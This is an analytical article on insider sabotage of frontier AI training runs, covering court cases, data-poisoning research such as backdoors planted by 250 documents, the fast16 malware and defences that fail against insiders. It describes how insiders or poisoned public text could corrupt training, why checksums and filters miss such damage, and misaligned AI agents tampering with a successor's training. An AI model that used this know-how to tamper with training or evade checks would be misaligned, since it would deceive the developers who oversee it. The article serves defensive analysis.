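# Insider sabotage of frontier AI training runs

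## What a training run consists of and what counts as sabotage

Insider sabotage of a frontier AI training run is deliberate, covert damage to the making of an advanced AI model by someone with legitimate access to the work: an employee, a contractor, an intern, or a staff member recruited by a foreign state. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a training run is the long computation that produces those weights from data. Nobody can tell by looking at the finished weights whether they are as good as they should have been, so developers rely on small experiments before the run, records kept during it, and tests afterwards. An insider may be able to damage any of these.

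### One model, from first experiments to release

Most developers publish little about how they reach their decisions. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six of the team's models, along with their intermediate states, training logs, data and code. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of one). It competes mostly with other open models, so it is only a stand-in for the closed systems whose developers disclose less.

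The main stage of training takes most of the computing power, so the team settles its key decisions beforehand by testing them on much smaller models. Many of those decisions concern hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose rather than values the model learns. For example, the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size sets how much text the model processes per step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the learning rate for the Flash version of that model rose during the first 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.00027 for most of a run on 32 trillion tokens, and fell to a tenth of that near the end.

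Researchers choose between settings by comparing the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which training is meant to lower. The K2 Team ran an ablation, a small experiment that changes one thing to learn its effect, on batch size. It had planned batches of about 67 million tokens, so it tested a scaled-down version of that size, and roughly half of that version, on three small models. Halving the batch cut the final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. On text held back from training, it cut the loss by 1.1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and raised it by 0.1 percent for the third. The team halved the planned batch size, which looks like a reasonable decision on mixed evidence, and that decision then applied to every step of a run on 15.1 trillion tokens.

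A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small runs, that predicts a larger run's loss from the model's size and the amount of data. The K2 Team had three candidate mixtures of web text, code, mathematics and instruction-style examples. It trained 33 small models on each mixture, fitted scaling laws to the results, and extrapolated to models about 20 times larger than the largest of them and to about 340 times as much data. It then used a second set of formulas to convert the predicted losses into predicted scores on 13 benchmarks (standard tests).

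In actual runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture rich in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 points, against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. The formulas predicted the reverse order at 31 billion parameters, with the web-heavy mixture ahead 57.4 to 55.1, and the team followed the formulas. Developers rely on such forecasts because training the losing mixture at full size to check would cost about as much as the run itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open model family, describes the same way of saving money. The people who run, fit and write up the small experiments therefore have a great deal of influence over the large one, and a wrong answer from them may never be tested directly.

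Other staff choose the training data. The K2 Team graded about 6.75 trillion tokens of web text by quality, removed duplicates, and used other models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of which it did not check for correctness. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of sound tokens. The team also searched the data for questions from the benchmarks it planned to report, because training on those questions inflates a model's scores. That search removed more than 88,000 documents, but it cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. Anyone who can edit the data sources, filters or mixture can alter the model without changing the training code.

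Pretraining comes next, when the model learns to predict text. For the flagship it lasted 450,000 steps. About every 250 steps the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. Every half hour a monitoring program checked the recent loss and, if it had stayed too high, relaunched the run from a checkpoint. Engineers could also rewind the run further by hand. In total, the flagship went back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a sudden jump in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by contrast, reports a run on 45 trillion tokens with no instability, so ordinary runs vary widely in how unstable they appear.

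The K2 Team treats automatic restarts as routine and distinguishes them from "interventions", which are deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. The engineers who can make these changes and choose which checkpoint to resume from have the most direct control over the weights.

The loss has to be interpreted carefully at this stage. When the team switched the flagship to a new data mixture partway through, the loss rose from about 0.88 to 1.10. The rise was not a sign of harm, because a model's losses on two different bodies of text are not directly comparable. Test scores can also fall without a matching jump in the loss, as they did at one checkpoint of the family's 3.7-billion-parameter model, by about 28 points on a broad knowledge test and about 15 on a mathematics test. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated.

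Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data. The flagship's midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens and shifted towards long documents, reasoning and code. Post-training then took 13.3 days. The team made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome and training reinforces whatever scored well. It then merged the five versions' weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished by training that model on demonstrations. The people who write the tasks and verifiers decide what counts as success, and the model learns to meet their definition even if it is wrong.

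Evaluation runs alongside all of this. An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its questions, tools and limits and collects its answers. Benchmark scores are sensitive to details of that software, so the K2 Team used a single harness for its own base models and their competitors. Whoever decides whether to deploy a model relies on evaluation results that someone else produced. The K2 Team's safety tests suggested that chat use of the larger models was viable with further testing and safeguards. For agentic use, where the model acts through tools, the results supported "conditional deployment only", with a human approving consequential actions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also asks developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate as part of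 the decision to deploy.

Contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people control each of these levers, although they record who did the work and not who held which permissions. *K2-Horizon* lists 20 core contributors under evaluation, four of whom also appear among the 13 under pre-training machine learning and infrastructure. Responsibilities are more concentrated in a smaller project. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits one person with the pretraining data mixture, and the same four people with model architecture, validation of the training software, the cluster, and the execution of the run, including emergency debugging. This isn't improper, but it means that in some teams the people who built a component are also the ones best placed to notice a fault in it.

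### Four conditions and some hard cases

An act counts as insider sabotage when it meets four conditions:

1. The person has authorised access to the developer's systems, code, data or decisions.
2. The act is deliberate, and the person means it to do damage.
3. The person conceals the act or its purpose.
4. The act damages the model, or the developer's knowledge about the model.

The first condition excludes hackers with stolen passwords and AI models that misbehave on their own initiative, although *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats such models as a kind of insider. If an employee directs an AI agent to do harm, the employee is the insider and the agent is their tool.

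An omission can count as sabotage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's insider threat category "virtual sabotage" includes noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures. An engineer meets all four conditions if they skip a check on purpose, hoping that a fault gets through, and record the check as done.

A careless bug is not sabotage, because nobody intended the harm. The K2 Team published an example from its own training data as a lesson. A large set of synthetic coding sessions all kept the project files in the same folder, so the model learned to look for them there. In tests that put the files elsewhere without saying where, the model needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40 percent. The team corrected the data from the fourth midtraining stage onwards. If someone had planted the flaw on purpose, the data and the damage would have looked the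 same, and only evidence about that person could have shown that it was sabotage.

An open refusal to work fails the third condition. A researcher who declines to join a project, or who resigns and says why, may delay a run by weeks, but the developer knows what it has lost and can reassign the work. An unannounced slowdown is harder to classify. It is sabotage if the researcher stalls in order to harm the run, invents technical reasons for the delay, and the model is worse as a result. If the researcher has only lost interest, it is a management problem.

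The hardest case to classify is a researcher who exaggerates a result to win promotion. The researcher has access, conceals what they did, and may damage the developer's largest run by leading it to adopt a bad setting. But they don't intend the damage and would be delighted if the setting worked, so this is research misconduct rather than sabotage. A researcher who knows that the setting will hurt the run and doesn't care is very close to the line between the two. The distinction matters less for a developer's defences than for a disciplinary hearing, because an independent repeat of the experiment can expose the false result in either case.

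### Theft, backdoors and the meaning of integrity

Information security has three broad aims. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information secret, integrity means keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means keeping them working when people need them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of a threat to each: the theft of model weights for confidentiality, a hidden backdoor in a frontier system for integrity, and an attack that knocks out a data centre for availability.

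Theft of weights falls outside the definition because it leaves the original model unchanged and the developer's measurements of it accurate, though a thief with a copy may do enormous harm. Sabotage is mainly an attack on integrity, but it is also an attack on availability when it slows training or repeatedly crashes it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on such triggers, lists inserting them, poisoning training sets and stealing weights as things that legitimate access makes easier. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage and model subversion. Model sabotage degrades what a model can do, for instance by making it less intelligent or making it waste computing power. Model subversion embeds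 behaviour that makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. It ranges from a broad political slant through backdoors to what they call secret loyalties, where a model would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger.

On that division, a backdoor is subversion. The fourth condition, damage to the developer's knowledge, is better read in terms of what the attacker is trying to achieve. A subverter wants a capable model that people will trust and deploy, while a saboteur wants to make the model worse or give the developer a false picture of it. A backdoor does leave the developer believing something false about its model, but if that were enough to meet the condition, any secret would meet it. An insider who falsifies a safety test so that a backdoored model passes does both, sabotaging the evaluation to help the subversion succeed.

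Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage the easier of the two to catch, because performance monitoring and benchmarks reveal a weakened model. Their argument is persuasive when the developer has a good reference for comparison. If somebody tampers with the weights midway through training, for example, the loss rises sharply compared with earlier checkpoints. The argument is less persuasive for a model of a size that nobody has trained before, because the developer can compare it only with a forecast from the small experiments, which an insider may also have had access to.

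Their analysis focuses on the poisoning of training data and sets aside attacks meant to slow development by introducing bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure. They still call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense AI race between the United States and China. Training infrastructure is an obvious target for an insider who already works on it.

### The run, the research and the evaluations

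Delaney and colleagues define sabotage more broadly. They treat sabotage of a company's internal AI research and development as a category of harm separate from misuse of a model and theft of its weights, and they include the corruption of training code, data and evaluations. They warn that such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. This is compatible with Banerjee and Aarne's optimism, which concerns degraded models, because a degraded model can be easy to spot even though corruption in the process for making and judging models is not.

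The stages a model goes through suggest three targets for sabotage. One is the training run itself, meaning the settings, code, data and machines that together produce the weights. Damage to the run makes the model late, or worse than it should have been for the money spent.

An insider can also sabotage the research used to plan a training run. If they falsify an ablation or a scaling law, every engineer who relies on it can work honestly and carefully and still train the wrong model. Comparing the configuration file with the approved plan won't reveal the sabotage, because the two will match and the plan itself is based on the false result.

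The evaluations are the remaining target. False results do not change the weights, but they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back, or to discard a good one and pay for another run.

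## Known cases of insiders damaging AI work and research

Two cases of insiders damaging AI work have reached courts in Beijing. In one, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, accused an intern of disrupting a project's training jobs. In the other, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of models and data. Neither has been proven to be an attack on a frontier model. Because both cases involve running jobs or stored files, they are relevant mainly to sabotage of training runs and provide little evidence about falsified research or evaluations.

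### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu worked on hyperparameter optimisation and reinforcement learning as an intern at ByteDance from 2021 until the company dismissed him in August 2024, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese news article about his later career. The affair became public in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had attacked the training of the company's large language model. According to the rumours, the attack affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars.

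ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but disputed the scale of the damage, calling the rumoured figures "seriously exaggerated" in a Reuters story published by The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. According to TechNode, the company also said that the intern had interfered with a research project in its commercialisation technology team, and that official projects and other business were unaffected. By then, headlines already carried a large figure. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, wrote that the intern "may have caused some real damage", but the headline gave $10 million as a fact.

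ByteDance gave its own account in a disciplinary notice on 5 November. Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* that the company alleged Tian, frustrated with how the team allocated its resources, tampered with code in June and July to disrupt model training tasks. ByteDance also reported him to his university and to two Chinese business alliances that promote corporate integrity.

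Tian denied it. He claimed that another intern had attacked the training tasks, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. He also complained to the police that people were spreading false stories about him, 凤凰网 reports. Unnamed ByteDance insiders told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the company sued because of these denials. On 25 November the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the suit. ByteDance wanted a public apology, 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for its losses and 20,000 yuan for expenses.

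The volume of coverage makes the allegation look better supported than it is. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, TechNode and Marketing-Interactive all rely on Southern Metropolis Daily. Reuters relies on another Chinese paper, which had the same internal notice. These reports all repeat one party's account, so they don't corroborate each other. Neither Chen nor Xu explains how the company traced the code changes to Tian, an important omission because Tian blamed someone else.

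The outcome of ByteDance's civil case against Tian emerged almost two years later, in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed him about his new AI company and reviewed a court ruling. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing resources for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong, but called it a "vigilante act" and said he had been retaliating in kind.

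The award, about $70,000, is a sixteenth of what ByteDance asked for and less than one percent of the $10 million in the 2024 headline. It is not a reliable measure of the damage, because a court that awards money for breach of contract may be applying the contract's terms rather than adding up wasted processor hours. The legal ground also differs from that of the 2024 suit, in which ByteDance claimed infringement losses, though 凤凰网 treats the ruling as the result of that suit. Its report mentions no finding that Tian had tampered with code.

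ByteDance alleged that Tian, out of resentment, wrote and altered code during June and July to attack a research project's training, while Tian admits to stopping one colleague's program. These are rather different acts, though the two accounts may describe the same events. Tian's remark about getting back at someone suggests that he thinks the other intern interfered first. That would fit with his blaming another intern in 2024, but the press accounts contain no evidence for it beyond his word.

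By ByteDance's account, the case meets all four conditions for insider sabotage, because Tian had access, meant to do damage, hid what he had done, and damaged a model under development. By Tian's account, he wanted the processors and his colleague lost work as a result, so it is doubtful that he meant to do damage. The public record shows only that an intern deliberately interrupted a colleague's computing job and that a court ordered him to pay for breaching his contract. The company's larger allegation remains unproven in public.

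This case gives developers no reason to expect saboteurs to perform poorly. In December 2024, days after the court accepted the suit, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. According to Yicai Global, the paper, on a new method of generating images, came from Peking University and the ByteDance department that had dismissed him.

### The deletion of 89 terabytes

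The second Beijing case is simpler but has worse sources. *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* is an August 2026 entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the entry, an algorithm engineer deliberately deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data to free server space for personal use, which crippled the company's AI research and development. The engineer received a prison sentence and had to pay damages. An AI system wrote this summary, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as its official view.

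An anonymous web page, 0dev's *Beijing Engineer Sentenced to Five Years for Deleting 89TB of AI Model*, gives more detail. It names the engineer as Wang, puts the sentence at five years and ten months, and describes the case as the city's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models. It also reports that the lost files included models that turn text into three-dimensional objects, and that the deletion ran for more than 17 hours. If that's right, the company lost about 5 terabytes an hour, and no one stopped the process before 89 terabytes were gone. These details are plausible and agree with the OECD entry where the two overlap, but they need confirmation from a court document or a named reporter before anyone relies on them heavily.

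It is unclear whether this was sabotage. The engineer certainly meant to destroy the files, since the goal was to free up space by deleting them, but someone can do that without wanting to harm the project.

The deletion was reckless if Wang thought nobody needed the files, but much worse if Wang knew the company was using them. The second case would be close to that of a researcher who promotes a setting while knowing it will hurt the run. The prison sentence suggests that the court did not accept an innocent mistake. Still, Wang's reported aim was to free disk space rather than to cause damage, and neither account mentions any concealment. Under the four conditions, this was deliberate destruction for private benefit, not insider sabotage.

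This reading is arguably too kind to people who wreck things out of indifference. Whether their actions count as sabotage matters little for defence, as with the researcher who exaggerates a result, because a malicious saboteur could use the same permissions. The label matters more when counting cases. On a strict reading, neither of the Beijing cases is a confirmed instance of insider sabotage of a training run. One lacks the required motive, and the other meets the definition only if ByteDance's unproven account is true.

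### Two cases from ordinary IT

Courts have established more about insiders who damaged ordinary company systems. None of these cases involved model training, but the insiders were in a similar position, with legitimate technical access that they used against their employers.

Han Bing was a database administrator at Lianjia, a large Chinese property brokerage. In June 2018, according to ITPro's *IT admin deletes company's databases and is jailed for seven years*, he used his administrator privileges to enter the company's financial system and delete data from two database servers and two application servers. This immediately left tens of thousands of employees without their salaries for an extended period, and the company had to pay to restore the data.

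The damage was easy to notice, but it was harder to show who had caused it. Forensic experts compared Wi-Fi connection logs and timestamps with the company's security footage. This was sensible because an administrator's account name in a log shows only that someone used the account. Wi-Fi records can show that a device was in the building at the time, and footage can show who was there. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the ByteDance case, where the 2024 dispute was over who had caused the damage.

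In the other case, from the United States, a federal jury convicted Davis Lu, a former developer at the manufacturer Eaton, of intentionally damaging protected computers in March 2025. He had written destructive code and deployed it on the company's global network. In August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, announced in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. The prosecutors describe the damage as severe.

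Lu's method was probably the closest of the four to sabotage of a training run, since he planted code, while Han and Wang deleted data. Planted code can keep doing damage after its author has logged off, whereas a person deleting files usually has to be logged in and does no further damage once the files are gone. A training run could be sabotaged in a similar way because it depends on a great deal of code that many people write and few reread. Lu's case also has the firmest finding about intent, because a jury had to be convinced that the damage was intentional.

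| Case | Access | Motive | Damage | How and when it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern in the commercial technology department | Resentment over resources (ByteDance); freeing computing power for others (Tian) | Wasted resources on a research project; ByteDance claimed 8 million yuan | ByteDance dismissed him at most three months after the alleged tampering began | Civil ruling for breach of contract: 500,000 yuan and loss of wages |
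| Beijing deletion | Algorithm engineer | Server space for personal use | 89 terabytes of models and data; research crippled | Deletion reportedly ran for over 17 hours | Five years and ten months in prison, plus damages |
| Lianjia, 2018 | Database administrator | — | Financial data on four servers; salaries unpaid | Damage visible at once; investigators matched Wi-Fi logs with camera footage | Seven years in prison |
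| Eaton, convicted 2025 | Developer | — | Severe damage to a global network | — | Four years in prison |

### Why quiet damage is missing from the record

In at least three of these cases the damage was impossible to overlook. Salaries stopped, a company's research halted, or a global network suffered severe damage. But known cases are subject to a selection effect. People outside a company usually hear about insider sabotage only after someone inside has noticed the damage and traced it to a person, and the matter has then gone to court or leaked. Obvious damage is more likely to get through each of these steps, so the known cases are weak evidence that insiders who turn on their employers tend to cause obvious damage.

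Sabotage has to be noticed before it can become a known case. A company soon discovers that a database is missing, but may never find out that a model is slightly worse than it should have been.

Court cases are a further selection, because a claimant has to show a loss. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought that ByteDance's demand for 8 million yuan was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. A company can count wasted processor hours or missing terabytes, but it would find it much harder to price the damage from a poor learning rate that everyone had approved in good faith because of false experimental results.

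Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024, but the public learned about it two months later, through rumours. The company sued him later still and, if the insiders' account is right, only because he would not admit what he had done. If he had confessed privately in August, outsiders might never have heard of the case. Other developers may be settling similar cases with a resignation and a confidentiality agreement, which would leave little evidence.

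Even if a complete list of public cases contained no quiet sabotage, it would not show that quiet sabotage is rare, because nobody has a good estimate of *p*, the chance that any one quiet act becomes public. If *n* quiet acts have taken place and they come to light independently of each other, the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If half of all quiet acts become public, five acts would all stay hidden only about 3 percent of the time, so a list without any would be good evidence that quiet sabotage is rare. If only one in a hundred becomes public, nearly 300 acts would still all stay hidden 5 percent of the time.

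The known cases are also skewed towards sabotage that was discovered quickly. Frontier training is recent, so there has been little time to discover sabotage that stays hidden for years. For example, an act of sabotage in 2024 that takes five years to uncover would not be known until 2029. The ByteDance case, discovered within three months, shows that some sabotage surfaces quickly, but it reveals little about how long sabotage typically stays hidden.

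The reported motives in the two AI cases are another reason to be careful about generalising from them. Both Tian and Wang reportedly wanted computing resources, which they could get only through visible acts, such as stopping a colleague's job to free processors or deleting files to free disk space. Making a colleague's model subtly worse would have freed neither. Someone who wants to make a model worse has reason to hide the damage, because it lasts longer if nobody notices it. Even a complete record of fights over computing resources would therefore be a poor guide to what such a person would do.

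None of this is evidence that hidden cases exist, because the selection effect means we would see few quiet cases whether they were common or rare. There are decent reasons to expect quiet sabotage to be the rarer kind. It takes patience and an understanding of how the model will respond, and an angry employee may want the employer to feel the damage straight away. Better evidence would have to come from developers who examine randomly chosen finished runs, including ones where nothing seemed wrong, and publish how often they find tampering.

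## How an insider differs from an outside attacker

All four people in these cases used, or allegedly used, access their employers had already given them. An outside attacker has to break in first or find a way to damage the model from a distance. This leads to several other differences, which together make many common security measures useless against insiders.

### Five points of comparison

An outsider who wants access to a training run must steal a password, exploit a software flaw or get a harmful program onto the right machine. Any of these steps can fail, and each gives the defenders a chance to notice. An insider can skip them by logging in as usual. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most technically capable attackers, but point out that even nation-states have a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to waste one on a minor target. A state that recruits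 an insider doesn't have to use one.

Insiders also know what a normal run looks like, which experiments the team trusts and where the monitoring has gaps. This knowledge is most useful for causing damage that goes unnoticed. An outsider has to steal it or piece it together from the little that developers publish. In a fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, Chinese operatives first break into engineers' accounts to learn how a company filters its training data, and then start poisoning public code.

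An outside attacker has no legitimate reason to be in the network, so defenders can treat everything the attacker did there as hostile. An insider usually has an innocent explanation, because engineers change learning rates and restart runs from earlier checkpoints as part of the job. An investigator would need to know why an engineer made a decision like this to judge it, and competent engineers often disagree about such decisions. Executives have even better cover because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

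Finding a flaw in the finished model does not show that anyone planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can develop exploitable weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. These "natural trojans" can work much like planted ones.

An insider probably leaves more traces than an outsider, but those traces are harder to recognise. Company systems record the insider's code changes, job launches and approvals under their own account, where they look like everybody else's work. An outsider's intrusion looks suspicious as soon as somebody notices it, but investigators may never identify the intruder. Insider cases can also lead to disputes about who was responsible, as the ByteDance case did.

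An insider has less reach than an outside attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as limited to their own access and expertise, whereas a state can assign a whole team. An insider who can edit the training data may be unable to change the tests that would reveal the damage. An outsider who takes over several accounts can get around that division of labour, and one who poisons public web pages may affect every developer that collects them. A small team may not divide its work this way, and so may lack this protection against insiders.

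### Poisoned data as an outside route

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. An outsider can do this without access to the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne give an example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Pliny managed this alone, but outsiders have little control over what happens to their text, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Filters may remove the text, the developer may not select it, or it may not have the intended effect.

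Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For the K2 Team's run on 15.1 trillion tokens, that would be about 15 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained every combination three times from different random starting points.

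The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The team then compared each model's output with and without the phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were not. The result depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

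The pattern held in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is a far simpler behaviour than stealing data. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few samples could poison a model of any size, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment tested.

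The study is weak evidence about sabotage that makes a model worse in general. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean documents counteracts what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. If a saboteur tried to make a model worse at mathematics, all the sound mathematics in the training data would counteract the bad, so the share of bad data probably would matter. The poisoned models also stayed coherent when the trigger was absent, and in the fine-tuning experiments they did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. If anything, this suggests that 250 such documents do not reduce a model's general abilities.

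Outsiders have a harder time reaching post-training data. Most of it comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. An insider can also read the filters and see what they would catch. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers expect attacks on public data and underestimate the threat from their own staff, and so vet post-training data less carefully than web text. But some post-training datasets are public, and a company that trains its models on users' ratings lets outsiders influence them. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though such contractors are insiders too.

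In January 2026, a group of supposed AI company insiders chose to attack from the outside. Their project, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. The Register broke the story. Futurism, which relays the report, quotes the project's website as saying that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which the group considers a threat to humanity. The claim that the members work for major US AI companies is a self-description, since it comes from The Register's source, who speaks as one of the project's insiders.

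If it is true, the choice makes some sense. A poisoned web page can reach many developers, while an employee can sabotage only one, and the page would leave no trace in the employer's logs. But the attacker gives up control over the result. Poison Fountain aims at general damage, and the 250-document result gives little reason to expect that to work. The K2 Team trained on trillions of mostly unchecked synthetic tokens, so a modest amount of buggy code may do very little. Futurism also says it is unclear how many websites will join in and how easily companies can filter out the material.

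### The fast16 malware

The nearest precedent for quiet sabotage of a large computation also came from outside. SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) analyses malware, with main components dating from 2005, that made engineering software produce wrong results while appearing to work normally. Symantec's *Fast16* (May 2026) confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives. It lowered figures such as the pressure, but only after the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion device.

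fast16 copied itself across the facility's network, so an engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on another machine there would probably have got the same wrong answer. SentinelOne says that a check on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. AI developers face the same problem if they replay part of a training run on machines that share the original's software and administrators. They also don't know in advance exactly how good a new model should be, whereas physics determines the right answer to an engineer's simulation.

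The people behind the fast16 malware needed to know much of what an insider would have known. They supported up to ten versions of the simulation software, and in at least one case they added an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the targeted engineers may have gone back to the older version when their results looked odd. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec's researchers raise the possibility that the attackers were receiving continuing intelligence about which version the engineers had installed, which a colleague in the same office would already have known. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did need an insider, and according to Zero Day, a Dutch mole secretly installed it in 2007.

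It is unclear what fast16 achieved. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably have thought their designs were failing and wasted time trying to fix them. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or just strange numbers.

The origin of fast16 is also disputed. SentinelOne found the name in a leaked list from the US National Security Agency, which told the agency's hackers how to react to other software they might find on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the agency knew about the malware and did not consider it hostile, but it doesn't prove that the agency wrote it. SentinelOne infers that a state was responsible but doesn't name one, and Symantec's analysis doesn't attribute the malware to anyone. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably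 US in origin", while Zero Day says the United States, Israel or another US ally likely created it. The Chinese security company Antiy, in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, treats it as American and accuses SentinelOne of timing its report to suit a US campaign against Iran.

The target is almost as uncertain. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but Albright, one of those experts, would not exclude North Korea or Syria. SentinelOne's claim that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years looks wrong. Zero Day and Antiy both put the gap at much less, because Stuxnet's makers deployed it years before researchers discovered it in 2010.

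### Defences that assume a stranger

Firewalls, software patches, phishing training and two-step logins make it harder for outsiders to gain access, but they don't stop insiders from misusing the access they already have. A two-step login only confirms an engineer's identity. Encrypted storage keeps out people without the key, but the engineer needs the key to work. Disconnecting the training cluster from the internet still leaves the staff who run it with access.

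Controls on software have a similar gap. For organisations worried about something like fast16, Symantec recommends listing the drivers on each machine, flagging unfamiliar ones and blocking unapproved programs. This is good advice against malware, but an insider may only have to change a number in an approved program, in which case nothing unfamiliar runs.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, to stop an attacker from replacing a model's weights with a poisoned version. These show only that the weights are the ones the run produced, so if an authorised engineer sabotaged the run itself, the sabotaged model will still have valid signatures. Filters for poisoned web text also miss private data added after filtering. They may fail even on the data they check. In one experiment Banerjee and Aarne describe,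 an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it knew exactly how the poisoning worked.

To Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge, no court has yet decided whether the main US computer crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. Davis Lu's conviction shows only that employees can be convicted of damaging their employer's computers.

Some security measures work against both insiders and outsiders, mainly those that limit what each user can do. If an engineer can't change the run's configuration alone, an outsider who steals that engineer's password can't either.

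### AI agents that work inside companies

AI agents now do a lot of work that used to require an employee with access. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of the code he contributed in December 2025, as Banerjee and Aarne note. An agent that edits training code has legitimate access and can read what the engineers read. A harmful change by such an agent could pass for an ordinary bug.

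Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, separately from human insiders. But they warn that a company that uses a model for AI research gives it ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training. That opportunity is the argument for treating agents as insiders. Tampering by an agent on its own initiative isn't insider sabotage, but the developer has to protect the same code and settings against both.

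An agent may also have a wider reach than any one employee. Copies of a single model might write the data filters, run the ablations and review the results. Dividing those jobs among several people limits the harm each can do, but copies of one model are likely to have the same goals and blind spots, so dividing the jobs among them gives much less protection.

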